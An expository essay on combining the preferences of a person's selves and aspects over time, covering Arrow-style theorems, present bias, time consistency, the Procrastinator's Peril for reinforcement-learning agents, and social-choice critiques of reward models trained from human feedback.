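Pettigrew finds Arrow's independence condition implausible for rankings, but weighted averages satisfy a version of it, because the combined utility of an outcome depends only on the selves' utilities for that outcome. This holds only if the weights are fixed in advance. If Ana gave less weight to a self whose utilities were far from those of the others, a change in that self's view of pensions could affect how travel compares with the house. A self is a dictator only if it gets all the weight.

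Averaging also respects any unanimous preference between outcomes. But when selves have different beliefs, it can overturn a unanimous preference between actions, as it did in the restaurant example with Isaak and Jeremy.

Pettigrew's argument for using an average, and not some other method, is that a compromise should lie no further than necessary from the attitudes it combines. He calls this the *principle of minimal mutilation*. Suppose three friends give the following utilities to two ways of spending an evening:

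| | Omar | Pepijn | Quentin | First compromise | Second compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Darts | 6 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The first compromise is bad because the second is closer to all three friends. If we plot each column as a point, the weighted averages of the friends' utilities fill the triangle with the friends at its corners. For any point outside the triangle, some other point is closer to all three corners, but this isn't true of any point inside the triangle or on its edge.

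This assumes that ordinary straight-line distance is the right measure of disagreement. Pettigrew derives that measure, up to a change of scale, from five conditions. Under one of these, reversing the order of two utilities on which two people had agreed always moves the people further apart, and by the same amount whenever the gaps are equal. That is a precise requirement for something as loose as closeness to somebody's opinion. The argument also doesn't determine the weights. It allows even the corners of the triangle, where one friend has all the weight and is therefore a dictator.

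### How much each self should count

Which job Aneri should choose depends on the weights given to her present and later selves. If her later self has weight w and her present self has weight 1 − w, then in the table of her two jobs, police work scores 2 + 5w and conservation scores 6. She should join the police only if w is greater than 0.8.

Pettigrew wants neither self to be a dictator, so he gives neither all the weight. If Aneri's present self had all the weight, she could change her values only if the change served the values she already has.

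Past selves may have a claim on a person because she benefits from their sacrifices, as Pettigrew suggested about parenthood. If this is their only claim, the years when Blandine wanted to play in a band count only to the extent that she now benefits from sacrifices she made then.

Pettigrew takes up Derek Parfit's idea that a person may reasonably care less about a future self when the psychological connections between them are weaker. Arif Ahmed objects that a person who weights her selves this way can be exploited. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable does not show that she is irrational.

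### How finely to describe the options

Matthias Hild raised a different objection in 2001, which applies to any rule that averages beliefs and utilities separately. Pettigrew illustrates it with Maura and Noni, who can stay at home or see a film called *Washington*. They both value staying at home at 0. The film may be about the president, or it may be a drama set in the city.

| | Chance of a film about the president | Utility of that film | Utility of a drama |
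|---|---|---|---|
| Maura | 75% | 3 | −5 |
| Noni | 25% | −5 | 3 |

Each of them expects a utility of 1 from going, because each thinks the film is probably the kind they like. Whether they should go depends on how finely we describe the outing. If we describe it simply as "seeing *Washington*", its average utility is 1 and they should go, but if we describe the two possible films separately, each has an average utility of −1 and they should stay at home.

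Using only the present self's beliefs does not remove the problem, because a later self's utility for a broadly described outcome still depends on that later self's beliefs. In Pettigrew's example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. The parent's utilities would change as he learned more about her over the years. Pettigrew concedes that his rule gives unstable advice in this case, but argues that he can answer the objection.

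Describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves cares about does not always solve this problem. Hild anticipated this remedy and constructed an endless series of finer and finer descriptions in which the combined preference reverses at every step. A real decision is unlikely to have that structure, but Ana may still find that her answer changes when she adds one more detail about the house, and she needs a reason to stop at one description and not the next.

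### Imposing a common scale

If Ana doubts that she can compare her selves at all, she can still relax independence, the other remedy. For each self, she sets the utility of the best option at 1 and the worst at 0, then adds up each option's utilities. In her table, the house gets 0.6 + 1 + 0 = 1.6, the pension 1.5 and travel 1.3. Doubling one of the original rows doesn't change these totals, since the rule rescales each row to run from 0 to 1.

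Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, defend rules of this kind. They use an example from David Pearce to show why a rule should depend on more than the two options it is comparing. Four of five children prefer x to y because x gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth child dies under x and recovers under y, and so prefers y. The children's preferences between x and y alone seem to favour x, but adding options in which one of the other four dies shows how little the extra toy matters to them compared with staying alive.

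Peitler and Schlag, much like Gibbard, hold that Arrow combined independence with a second restriction, that removing an option must not change the ranking of the rest. They get two rules by relaxing one restriction at a time. *Menu-contingent utilitarianism* sets the scale from 0 to 1 by the available options. *Setting-contingent utilitarianism* sets it by all the options possible in that kind of situation, whether or not they are available.

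The two rules give different results if Ana can no longer buy a pension. The first rule now uses only travel and the house to set the scale, so each self gives 1 to the one it prefers and 0 to the other, and travel wins by two to one. With two options, this rule is the same as majority voting, so Ana's choices from the three possible pairs form her original cycle. The second rule still uses the pension to set the scale, so the house stays ahead of travel by 1.6 to 1.3.

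But under the second rule, options she can never have can change which option wins. Suppose that at 45 she would give a castle a utility of 30, three times that of the house, and that at 25 and 65 she would rank it between her best and worst options. The rule then scales her utilities at 45 to 0 for travel, a third for the house and a sixth for the pension. Travel now wins with a total of 1.3, against about 1.17 for the pension and 0.93 for the house.

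Pettigrew makes a similar objection to scales from 0 to 1. He imagines Michael, who keeps thinking of worse horrors, so the utility of a lemon ice cream keeps rising on his scale. Peitler and Schlag limit the scale to what is possible in a given setting. This works well in their example of a market, where the prices a seller might charge set the bounds. It is less clear what sets the bounds on the lives Ana might have led.

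Peitler and Schlag also prove that each rule is the only one to meet a certain set of conditions, provided there are enough possible options (ten are enough for three selves). Both sets of conditions require the overall preference between gambles to satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. They also include *strong Pareto*, under which x ranks above y if every self finds x at least as good and at least one strictly prefers it, and *anonymity*, under which it doesn't matter which self holds which preferences.

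Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the first two of these conditions are enough to make the overall utility a weighted sum of the selves' utilities. If Ana could spend the whole inheritance on any one of her three selves, and each option were the best for that self and the worst for the other two, anonymity would help to show that the three options must tie. When each self's utility is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, they tie only if the weights are equal. Unlike Pettigrew's rule, anonymity doesn't allow Ana to count a distant self for less than her present one.

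### One person's well-being over time

Peitler and Schlag apply the first rule to a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption across several periods. Each period's self values its own consumption in full and later consumption less. The *discount factor* is the weight a self gives to a benefit one period later, relative to the same benefit now. Some people also discount everything that is not immediate by an extra amount, and so abandon their plans when the time comes to carry them out.

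Economists often judge such a person's welfare by the first self's utility, leaving out the extra discount. Peitler and Schlag object that this violates strong Pareto, even for a person who has no extra discount. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and utility is proportional to consumption. One plan gives her 10 units in each of the first two periods. Another gives her 1 and then 20, and the two plans are the same from the third period on. The first self values the first two periods at 19 under either plan, while the second self prefers the second plan. If the selves don't care about past consumption, later selves are indifferent between the plans. Under strong Pareto, the second plan should therefore rank higher, but the two are equal by the first self's utility.

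With the same assumptions and three periods, the first self's utility and menu-contingent utilitarianism give these weights to a unit of consumption:

| Period | First self's utility | Menu-contingent utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2.71 |

A unit in the third period counts for all three selves, because the first two look forward to it. The first self values it at 0.81, the second at 0.9 and the third at 1. A unit in the first period counts only for the first self. In this simple case, under the rule she should therefore save everything for the last period. If each further unit were worth less than the one before, she would spread out her consumption but still consume more in later periods.

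This advice depends on the assumption that the selves don't care about their past. Peitler and Schlag adopt this assumption as a benchmark and leave it for others to examine. If Ana at 65 were glad to have travelled at 25, the journey would also count for her later selves, and she would have less reason to postpone it.

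## Different discount rates and inconsistency over time

A person may discount different aspects of her options at different rates, even when they are measured on a common scale. Suppose Ana, at 45, judges her options by enjoyment and security, weighted equally. Her annual discount factor is 0.5 for enjoyment and 0.9 for security. The overall weight she gives a future benefit is the average of its weights for the two aspects.

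| Years away | Enjoyment | Security | Average | Average as a share of the previous year's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.729 | 0.427 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.656 | 0.359 | 0.84 |

Ana can have 10 units of benefit now or 14 in a year. Waiting is worth 14 × 0.7 = 9.8 to her, so she takes the 10. A year earlier, the 10 would have been worth 10 × 0.7 = 7 and the 14, then two years away, would have been worth 14 × 0.53 = 7.42, so she would have planned to wait. She would then have abandoned that plan when the time came, despite learning nothing new and still caring about the same things.

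Neither aspect would produce this reversal by itself. If Ana cared only about enjoyment, she would take the 10 whenever she considered the choice, because 14 × 0.5 is 7. If she cared only about security, she would always wait, because 14 × 0.9 is 12.6. Under either aspect alone, delaying both options by a year multiplies their values by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

The average weight falls by a smaller proportion each year. A constant factor of 0.7 would give a weight of 0.49 after two years, but the average of 0.25 and 0.81 is 0.53. The weight for enjoyment shrinks so fast that security soon accounts for most of the average, which then falls by little more than a tenth each year. Ana gains by waiting a year for 14 instead of taking 10 if the later year's weight is more than 10/14, or about 0.71, of the earlier year's. This ratio is 0.70 for the first year of waiting and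 0.76 for the second, as the last column of the table shows.

### Present bias

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, call a preference *present-biased* if postponing two rewards by the same amount can make a person more willing to wait for the later one, but never less willing. They prove that a weighted average is always present-biased if it gives weight to at least two different discount factors, provided all the parts value a single period's benefit in the same way. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t periods away is 1/(1 + t), which is a half after one period, a third after two, and so on. This is *hyperbolic discounting*, a formula psychologists had already proposed to describe how animals and people respond to delays.

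People reverse their choices in this direction. In a 2012 talk with the same title, Jackson and Yariv cite an experiment by Ainslie and Haslam, published in 1992, in which a majority preferred a $100 cheque today to a $200 cheque they could cash in two years. A majority also preferred $200 in eight years to $100 in six. No constant discount factor fits both answers, but two equally weighted motives with annual discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 fit them. If value is proportional to money, the $200 in the first choice is worth $89 today, less than the $100. In the second choice, the $200 is worth $17.20 today and the $100 is worth $13.90.

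The fit doesn't prove that these people had two motives, because uncertainty can have the same effect. Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that someone with a single motive also averages several constant rates if they aren't sure how quickly the chance of ever being paid declines.

### A dictator or inconsistency

Ana might hope to avoid reversals by combining her aspects in some other way. Jackson and Yariv's main theorem leaves her little room. Each part values a whole stream of outcomes c₁, c₂, c₃, … by adding up the benefits of all the periods, discounted at its own constant rate. A smooth utility function V, which need not be an average, represents the overall preference. V must meet two conditions:

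- *Unanimity*: if every part finds one stream at least as good as another, so does V, and if every part strictly prefers it, so does V.
- *Time consistency*, in Jackson and Yariv's sense: adding the same outcome to the front of two streams doesn't change how V ranks them, and neither do any periods in which the streams are the same.

If no two parts have the same discount factor, any V that meets both conditions ranks all streams exactly as one of the parts does, which makes that part a dictator.

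The proof begins with Koopmans's result that any continuous V that is time consistent in this sense must discount at a constant rate. Suppose Ana uses the compromise factor of 0.7. The table shows what happens if she gains 48 units in the first period, loses 140 in the second and gains 100 in the third.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | +48 | −140 | +100 | |
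| Enjoyment (0.5) | +48 | −70 | +25 | +3 |
| Security (0.9) | +48 | −126 | +81 | +3 |
| Ana's compromise (0.7) | +48 | −98 | +49 | −1 |

The change is better for both enjoyment and security, yet Ana rejects it, which violates unanimity. For enjoyment, the early gain outweighs the loss in the middle, and for security, the late gain outweighs it. Her compromise gives the second period too much weight relative to the other two.

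The same construction works against any factor δ that differs from all the parts' own. A gain of 1, a loss of 2/δ and a gain of 1/δ² leave the overall preference indifferent. For a part with factor δᵢ, the change is worth

1 − 2δᵢ/δ + δᵢ²/δ² = (1 − δᵢ/δ)²,

which is positive unless δᵢ equals δ. If we reduce the first gain slightly, every part still benefits but the overall preference is against the change. (Jackson and Yariv use very small changes, so that it doesn't matter if extra units are worth less and less.) Ana's overall discount factor must therefore be either 0.5 or 0.9. A similar construction over five periods shows that she must also value each period's outcome as that aspect does.

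With only two periods, the average factor of 0.7 would satisfy both conditions. The problem also disappears if all the parts have the same discount factor, even if they value outcomes differently, because Ana can then average their values period by period. Jackson and Yariv show that if she keeps unanimity but lets her discount factor vary with how far away the benefit is, she must use a weighted average of the parts, and so is present-biased unless one part has all the weight.

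Majority voting doesn't help either. Take three parts with factors of 0, 0.5 and 1, and three streams that each last three years.

| Stream | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11 | 4 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, each by two to one. The discount factors can be ordered from lowest to highest, but the rankings of the streams are not single-peaked, so the part with the median factor doesn't decide the result. The least patient part ranks the streams only by their first-year benefits and the most patient only by their totals, while the ranking of the part in between depends more on how the benefits are spread over the years.

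### Planners in a laboratory

Jackson and Yariv also tested how people combine preferences that differ in patience. Sixty subjects at a laboratory in Los Angeles each made 38 choices on behalf of groups of three. Jackson and Yariv assigned discount factors to the group members so that nobody's own impatience would affect the results. Tokens of three colours stood for three periods. A member with a discount factor of 0.9 would get 1 cent for a token of the first colour, 0.9 cents for one of the second and 0.81 cents for one of the third. The subjects usually saw only the resulting payoffs, and each earned what a group member received from another subject's choice.

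The table shows the payoffs for two of the choices. In both, one member had a discount factor of 0.2, another had a factor of 0.9, and a third got the same amount whatever the planner chose.

| Tokens | Member with 0.2 | Member with 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 in period 1 | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| or 160 in period 2 | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 in period 2 | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
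| or 160 in period 3 | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

A planner who maximises the total takes the earlier tokens in the first choice and the later tokens in the second. More than a third of the subjects did this. Across all such choices, three quarters of the planners were present-biased and one of the sixty was consistent. Just under a third acted as if they cared only about the total, and the others also gave some weight to equality. Jackson and Yariv later published the experiment separately as *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014).

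The experiment is good evidence that many people add up others' payoffs even when this leads to reversals. It is weaker evidence about how a person combines her own motives, because the planners had no stake in their choices, and someone who wants both to eat well and to save has no list of payoffs to add up.

### Weights that change with time

In an early abstract, *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv drew the conclusion for one person, that a decision-maker with several "personalities" must be time inconsistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, reply that the theorem doesn't establish this, because its condition runs together properties that we should keep apart:

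- *Stationarity* concerns two choices that Ana considers on the same day. If she prefers 10 now to 14 in a year, she also prefers 10 in a year to 14 in two years.
- *Time invariance* concerns the same delays on different days. If she prefers 10 at once to 14 a year later today, she will have the same preference next year.
- *Time consistency* concerns the same dates on different days. If in 2030 she prefers getting 14 in 2032 to getting 10 in 2031, she will still prefer it in 2031.

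Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third, as Yoram Halevy observed in 2015. Jackson and Yariv's condition amounts to stationarity and time invariance together. Since averaging violates stationarity, Ana can't have both of the other properties, but she can keep time consistency if she gives up time invariance.

To stay consistent over time, she multiplies each aspect's weight by that aspect's discount factor every year and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If she starts with equal weights, after a year enjoyment has 36 per cent and security 64 per cent. The 14 is then worth about 10.6 to her, so she waits, as she had planned. Only these weights make a weighted average time consistent, but they keep shifting towards the most patient aspect. After ten years, enjoyment has only about 0.3 per cent.

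Millner and Heal defend such weights with the story of Ada and Bertha, twins who inherit a fortune at sixty. A planner divides it equally. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent much of her share, while patient Bertha has saved hers. A time-invariant planner would now divide what remains of the fortune equally again, giving some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha and think Ada should live with the results of her spending.

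The argument is less persuasive when applied to one person. Ana can't be unfair to her concern for security, or hold her desire for enjoyment responsible for having had its share early. She could still reason that she has already had her fun and should now keep to her plan, but then she has to decide when the plan began. The day of the inheritance is a natural starting point for the twins. Ana could start from her first job or from last Tuesday, and each date would give her aspects different weights today.

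Millner and Heal think time invariance is more plausible for successive groups of people. In their example, a nation finds oil, and the citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract, based on their own views about the future. A person's selves may be more like these generations than like the twins, since each self considers the decision afresh and earlier selves can't object.

Households seem to behave more like the planner who remembers. According to Millner and Heal, Adams and colleagues found in 2014 that constant weights and a common discount factor could not explain couples' spending, while weights that shift over time often could. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2018) derives such shifting weights from an efficient plan for a group that saves and invests together. In that model, the impatient members consume more at first and the patient ones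 more later.

Millner and Heal also object to the laboratory evidence. Each planner chose once between fixed streams, and nobody lived through the first period and then reconsidered. The choices therefore show violations of stationarity but can't show whether the planners would have abandoned a plan.

### Work, play and a single reward

The same difficulty arises in designing artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act so as to maximise a sum of numerical rewards, with later rewards discounted. A reward is *Markovian* if it depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that no such reward can combine objectives with different discount factors and also meet four axioms:

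- Each objective, and the combined preference, satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility.
- Each is *dynamically consistent*, so today's preference between two plans for tomorrow is the same as tomorrow's.
- If every objective is indifferent between two prospects, so is the combined preference. This is *Pareto indifference*.
- The method works for every set of objectives that meet the first two axioms, and each objective makes some difference to the result.

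The proof rests on Harsanyi's theorem, by which the first and third axioms make the combined value a weighted sum with fixed weights. Suppose two plans for tomorrow onwards are equally good for enjoyment and differ only in security. Seen from today, the difference between them shrinks to 0.9 of its size, so the combined discount factor must be 0.9. Two plans that differ only in enjoyment show that it must be 0.5. (Pitis lets discount factors vary with the state and action, and the argument still holds.)

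Pitis illustrates the problem with the "Procrastinator's Peril", in which an agent either works or plays each day. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two objectives.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

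The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again and puts off work until the day after. It ends up always playing, the worst of the four plans. To carry out the best plan, it would have to remember that it had already played.

Pitis's first remedy is for the agent to keep a record of the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, just as Ana did with the shifting weights. If both weights start at 1, after one day play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Playing again would now add 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while working would add 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works. It needs to store only one extra number for each objective, not its whole history. The reward then depends on the past, unless we count those numbers as part of the present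 state.

This keeps the agent to its plan, but the plan is the one it preferred on the first day. As in Ferejohn and Page's theorem about generations, preferences in the first period determine the choices for all the others. Pitis thinks a present self should not be bound by the preferences of its past selves, and suggests two compromises.

One option is for the agent to commit for a limited number of steps and then reset the weights. The first day's self loses little from the reset, because it hardly cares about the distant future. If the agent plays on the first day and then works for 30 days, that self is already better off than if the agent had always worked, whatever happens afterwards. But the agent plays for another day after each reset.

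The other compromise, *historical discounting*, lets the influence of the past fade. At each step, the agent gives a share η to the inherited weights and the rest to the fresh weights. Pitis tries this on an agent whose tastes change over the first ten steps, from wanting to play every day to wanting to play only occasionally.

| Share of the past, η | What the agent does | Value to the first day's self |
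|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 | 3.105 |
| 1 | plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With a share of 0.9, the first day's self gets about 97 per cent of the most it could have, and the agent still adapts to its new tastes but loses some dynamic consistency. The mathematics doesn't determine how large η should be, which is the question Blandine raised about her years of wanting to join a band.

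### Foreseeing what later selves will do

So far Ana has either failed to notice her inconsistency or changed her weights to remove it. She could also accept it and plan around it. In the 1950s, Robert Strotz distinguished three ways of dealing with such conflicts, which *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) reviews. A *naive* person always follows the plan that looks best at the moment and doesn't expect to abandon it. A *precommitted* person chooses a plan once and binds herself to it. A *sophisticated* person can't bind herself, but predicts what her later selves will do and chooses her best response.

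Suppose that, a year before she can choose between 10 and 14, Ana can also take 7.2 at once.

| Ana is | What she does | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| naive | refuses 7.2 because she expects to wait for 14, then takes 10 | 7 |
| sophisticated | takes 7.2 because she knows that she would take 10 | 7.2 |
| precommitted | signs an agreement to receive only the 14 | 7.42 |

The sophisticated plan is an *intrapersonal equilibrium*, meaning that each self's action is best by that self's own preferences, given that all later selves will follow the plan. Even so, the first self would often accept a loss to bind the later ones. He and Zhou take the popularity of commitment devices as a sign that some people want to precommit.

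He and Zhou cite Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin's (1999) result that a sophisticated person tempted by an immediate reward acts too early and does worse in the long run than a naive one. This can happen to Ana, who ends up with 10 units if she is naive and 7.2 if she is sophisticated. By her average at the start, the sophisticated choice is better, but for security the naive outcome is worth 9 and is clearly preferable. He and Zhou conclude that there is no uniform standard for ranking the three types.

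In the Procrastinator's Peril, a person who foresees their later choices still procrastinates. Under He and Zhou's definition, an action can depend only on the date and the present state. Today's choice then has no effect on what later selves do, so each self plays, because playing is worth 0.5 and working only 0.3. Always playing is the only equilibrium, even though every day's self would prefer, by 3 to 1, that they all work.

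A record of the past can change this if later selves respond to it. Suppose the agent follows the rule "play on the first day, then work, but after any lapse play for ever". Each later self now gets 3 by working and only 1 by playing, so it chooses to work. The rule is an equilibrium, provided that the selves after a lapse do keep playing. They may prefer to start working again, and if earlier selves expect that, the threat of playing for ever no longer deters them from lapsing.

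### How these theorems differ from Arrow's

All three theorems concern rules that respect agreement among the parts and produce a complete and transitive overall preference, but their other assumptions differ.

| | Arrow | Jackson and Yariv | Pitis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rule may use | orderings only | utilities | utilities |
| Cases it must cover | every profile | one profile is enough | every set of consistent objectives |
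| Respect for agreement | weak Pareto | unanimity | Pareto indifference |
| Independence | required | not required | not required |
| Power of the parts | no dictator | no dictator | each objective makes a difference |
| Consistency over time | not required | required | required |

(Pitis's axioms of expected utility include one called "independence", but it concerns gambles and not irrelevant alternatives.)

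Allowing comparisons of utility can avoid Arrow's impossibility result, but not the other two, which already let a rule use such comparisons. Giving up independence doesn't help either, because neither of those two theorems assumes it. Jackson and Yariv's result resembles the theorems about a single table of rankings, but it lacks their neutrality condition. It therefore allows different profiles to have different dictators, so enjoyment might determine Ana's choices in one life and security in another.

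Jackson and Yariv's theorem also requires much less disagreement than Arrow's. It holds even with only two parts that discount at slightly different rates and agree about everything else. If the parts share a discount factor, both of the newer theorems allow a compromise, however much the parts disagree about what is good in each period. Pitis asks, but does not settle, whether there might be an objectively correct rate of time preference that every part ought to use.

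## Combining the values of people and of AI systems

People who design AI systems must combine values in several settings. A company that trains a chatbot asks many people which answers they prefer, and must turn their opinions into one standard. A personal AI assistant may serve one user for years while that user's preferences change, sometimes because of the assistant. A single system may also have several objectives, such as helpfulness and honesty, which can favour different actions. Researchers treat all of these as part of *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems act according to people's intentions and values.

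| Setting | Voters | Options | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people guide one system | the people who judge its answers | possible answers to a prompt | a few comparisons from each person |
| One user changes | the user's earlier and later selves | the system's courses of action | each self's ratings, if anyone can find them out |
| One system has several objectives | objectives, principles or influences | the system's possible actions | ratings or rankings, depending on the design |

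All five of Arrow's conditions make sense when many people guide one system, because the voters are separate people with a claim to be heard. The conditions fit a single user who changes over time less well, because Arrow's theorem needs a fixed list of voters and the system's actions can determine which later selves exist. When the voters are objectives inside one system, Hurley's objection to unrestricted domain applies again, since an honesty objective can't rank a lie above the truth. A designer may even want one objective to be a dictator, for example if avoiding serious harm should always override being helpful.

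### From comparisons to one score

Developers first train a language model to continue text, then adjust it so that people prefer its answers. Their usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People called annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that scores each answer. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers while keeping it close to its earlier behaviour.

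The scores usually come from a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) and r(y) are the scores of two answers, the probability that an annotator prefers x to y is

1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Equal scores correspond to an even split among annotators. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer x, the scores that fit best differ by about 0.85. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy observations of one truth. Condorcet thought of voters the same way. This is reasonable when the question is whether a sum is correct, but much less so when people differ in what they value.

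With three or more answers, a single list of scores often can't match every majority. Suppose annotators compare all pairs equally often and each answer can have any score. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted share of wins against the others equals its actual average share. A higher score means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers by their actual averages, as the Borda count does. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats this result as established, and Halpern and colleagues trace part of it back to Ernst Zermelo.

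In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 people and three options, which could be three answers to one prompt.

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Majorities prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10, and C to A by 15 to 8, which forms a cycle. The reward model's best-fitting scores are about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A. These scores still produce an ordering, but they imply that 56 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 48 per cent do.

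This ordering requires giving up independence. If the nine people in the third row swapped C and A, A would have the highest score and B the next highest, so A would overtake B even though nobody had changed their mind about those two.

Conitzer and colleagues apply two other methods to the same 23 people's preferences and get different results. Instant runoff, which eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes and recounts, ranks the answers A, B, C. Condorcet's proposal, which drops the narrowest majority, ranks them B, C, A. Some developers replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the scores. In this example, each answer wins one contest and loses one, so all three would tie.

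The scores also depend on how many versions of an answer are in the pool. Language models often produce the same answer in slightly different words. Suppose the pool contains a second version of C, and that people split evenly between the two versions. B then has the highest average instead of C. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others, which gives less weight to answers that are similar to others in the pool. If each version of C gets half the weight, C leads again. The developers must still decide how to measure similarity, and this choice can affect the scores.

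### What the scores leave out

A gap between two scores reflects how many people chose one answer over the other, not how much they cared, so the scores can't be read as cardinal utilities that combine everyone's preferences. Suppose 60 of 100 people slightly prefer x and would each gain 1 unit from it, while the other 40 strongly prefer y and would each gain 10 units from it. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, x gets the higher score, although y would do 400 units of good and x only 60. The comparisons would look the same if all 100 people cared equally.

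People's inconsistency can give some indication of how strong their preferences are. Someone who strongly prefers x to y will choose x almost every time, whereas someone who hardly cares will often choose y. Developers could use this pattern only if strength of preference affected everyone's choices in the same way. Otherwise, they couldn't tell a careless annotator with strong views from a careful one with weak views.

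Asking each person for more information helps. With only one comparison per person, nobody can tell a population that is indifferent between two answers from one that is bitterly split in half. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to recover how preferences are distributed, under some assumptions about their structure. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is. These methods still rely on an assumption about how one person's answers compare with another's, just as Ana needed a common scale for her selves.

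### When training overrides agreement

If the reward model can give each answer any score, standard training satisfies weak Pareto, because an answer that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score. In practice the reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so it relies on features that answers share and can't adjust each score separately. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that standard training can then rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first.

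They considered scores that are weighted sums of known features. A small version of their construction uses two features, length and courtesy. Sixty per cent of annotators like long answers and care four times as much about a unit of courtesy as about a unit of length. The other 40 per cent like short answers and don't care about courtesy.

| Answer | Length | Courtesy | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
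| a | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −0.01 | 0.005 | −0.001 |

We measure length and courtesy relative to c. Answer d is slightly shorter and slightly more courteous than c. The larger group prefers d because it is more courteous, and the smaller group prefers it because it is shorter. But the comparisons of a and b with c and d largely determine the weights, which are about 0.19 for length and 0.13 for courtesy. With these weights, d loses more from being shorter than it gains from being more courteous, so it scores below c.

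Ge and colleagues proved that this can happen with any method in a broad family of fitting methods, including the usual one. These methods can also fail to produce the majority's ordering even when such an ordering exists and some set of weights would produce it. Penalising only disagreements with the majority solves this second problem, but no linear rule of this kind that uses only the majority's preference between each pair of answers can satisfy weak Pareto.

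The rule that Ge and colleagues propose does both. It first excludes every ranking that overrides a unanimous preference. It then gives first place to the answer that beats the most others by majority, choosing only among answers that some remaining set of weights can put first. It fills the other places in the same way. The rule still breaks independence in general, because the number of other answers that x beats can change even when nobody changes how they compare x with y. Ge and colleagues present their results as a framework for comparing methods and do not claim that their rule outperforms existing training.

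According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy later showed that weak Pareto also fails for kinds of reward model richer than weighted sums. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm that violates unanimous and majority preferences less often than the standard linear method, including on data with majority cycles. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes models by their impacts on people rather than their internal parameters. This makes it easier to train for goals other than the highest total benefit, which matters because several studies cited in the paper found that standard training gives too little weight to minorities.

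### Answering by lottery

Another response is to give up the single ranking. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, developers train a language model directly on the comparisons, without reducing them to scores. They look for a way of answering that does as well as possible against every alternative when people compare the two. If the majorities form a cycle, the result is a lottery over answers.

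For the 23 people above, the lottery picks A with probability 3/11, B with probability 7/11 and C with probability 1/11. B beats C by 3 votes, C beats A by 7 and A beats B by 1, and each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The lottery's average margin against any fixed answer is zero. It picks C least often, although C gets the highest score under standard training.

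Conitzer and colleagues think varying the answer may be fair on controversial questions, since any one answer leaves out considerations on some side. But two people who ask the same question may then get different answers, and neither can tell from the answer alone that it was one of several.

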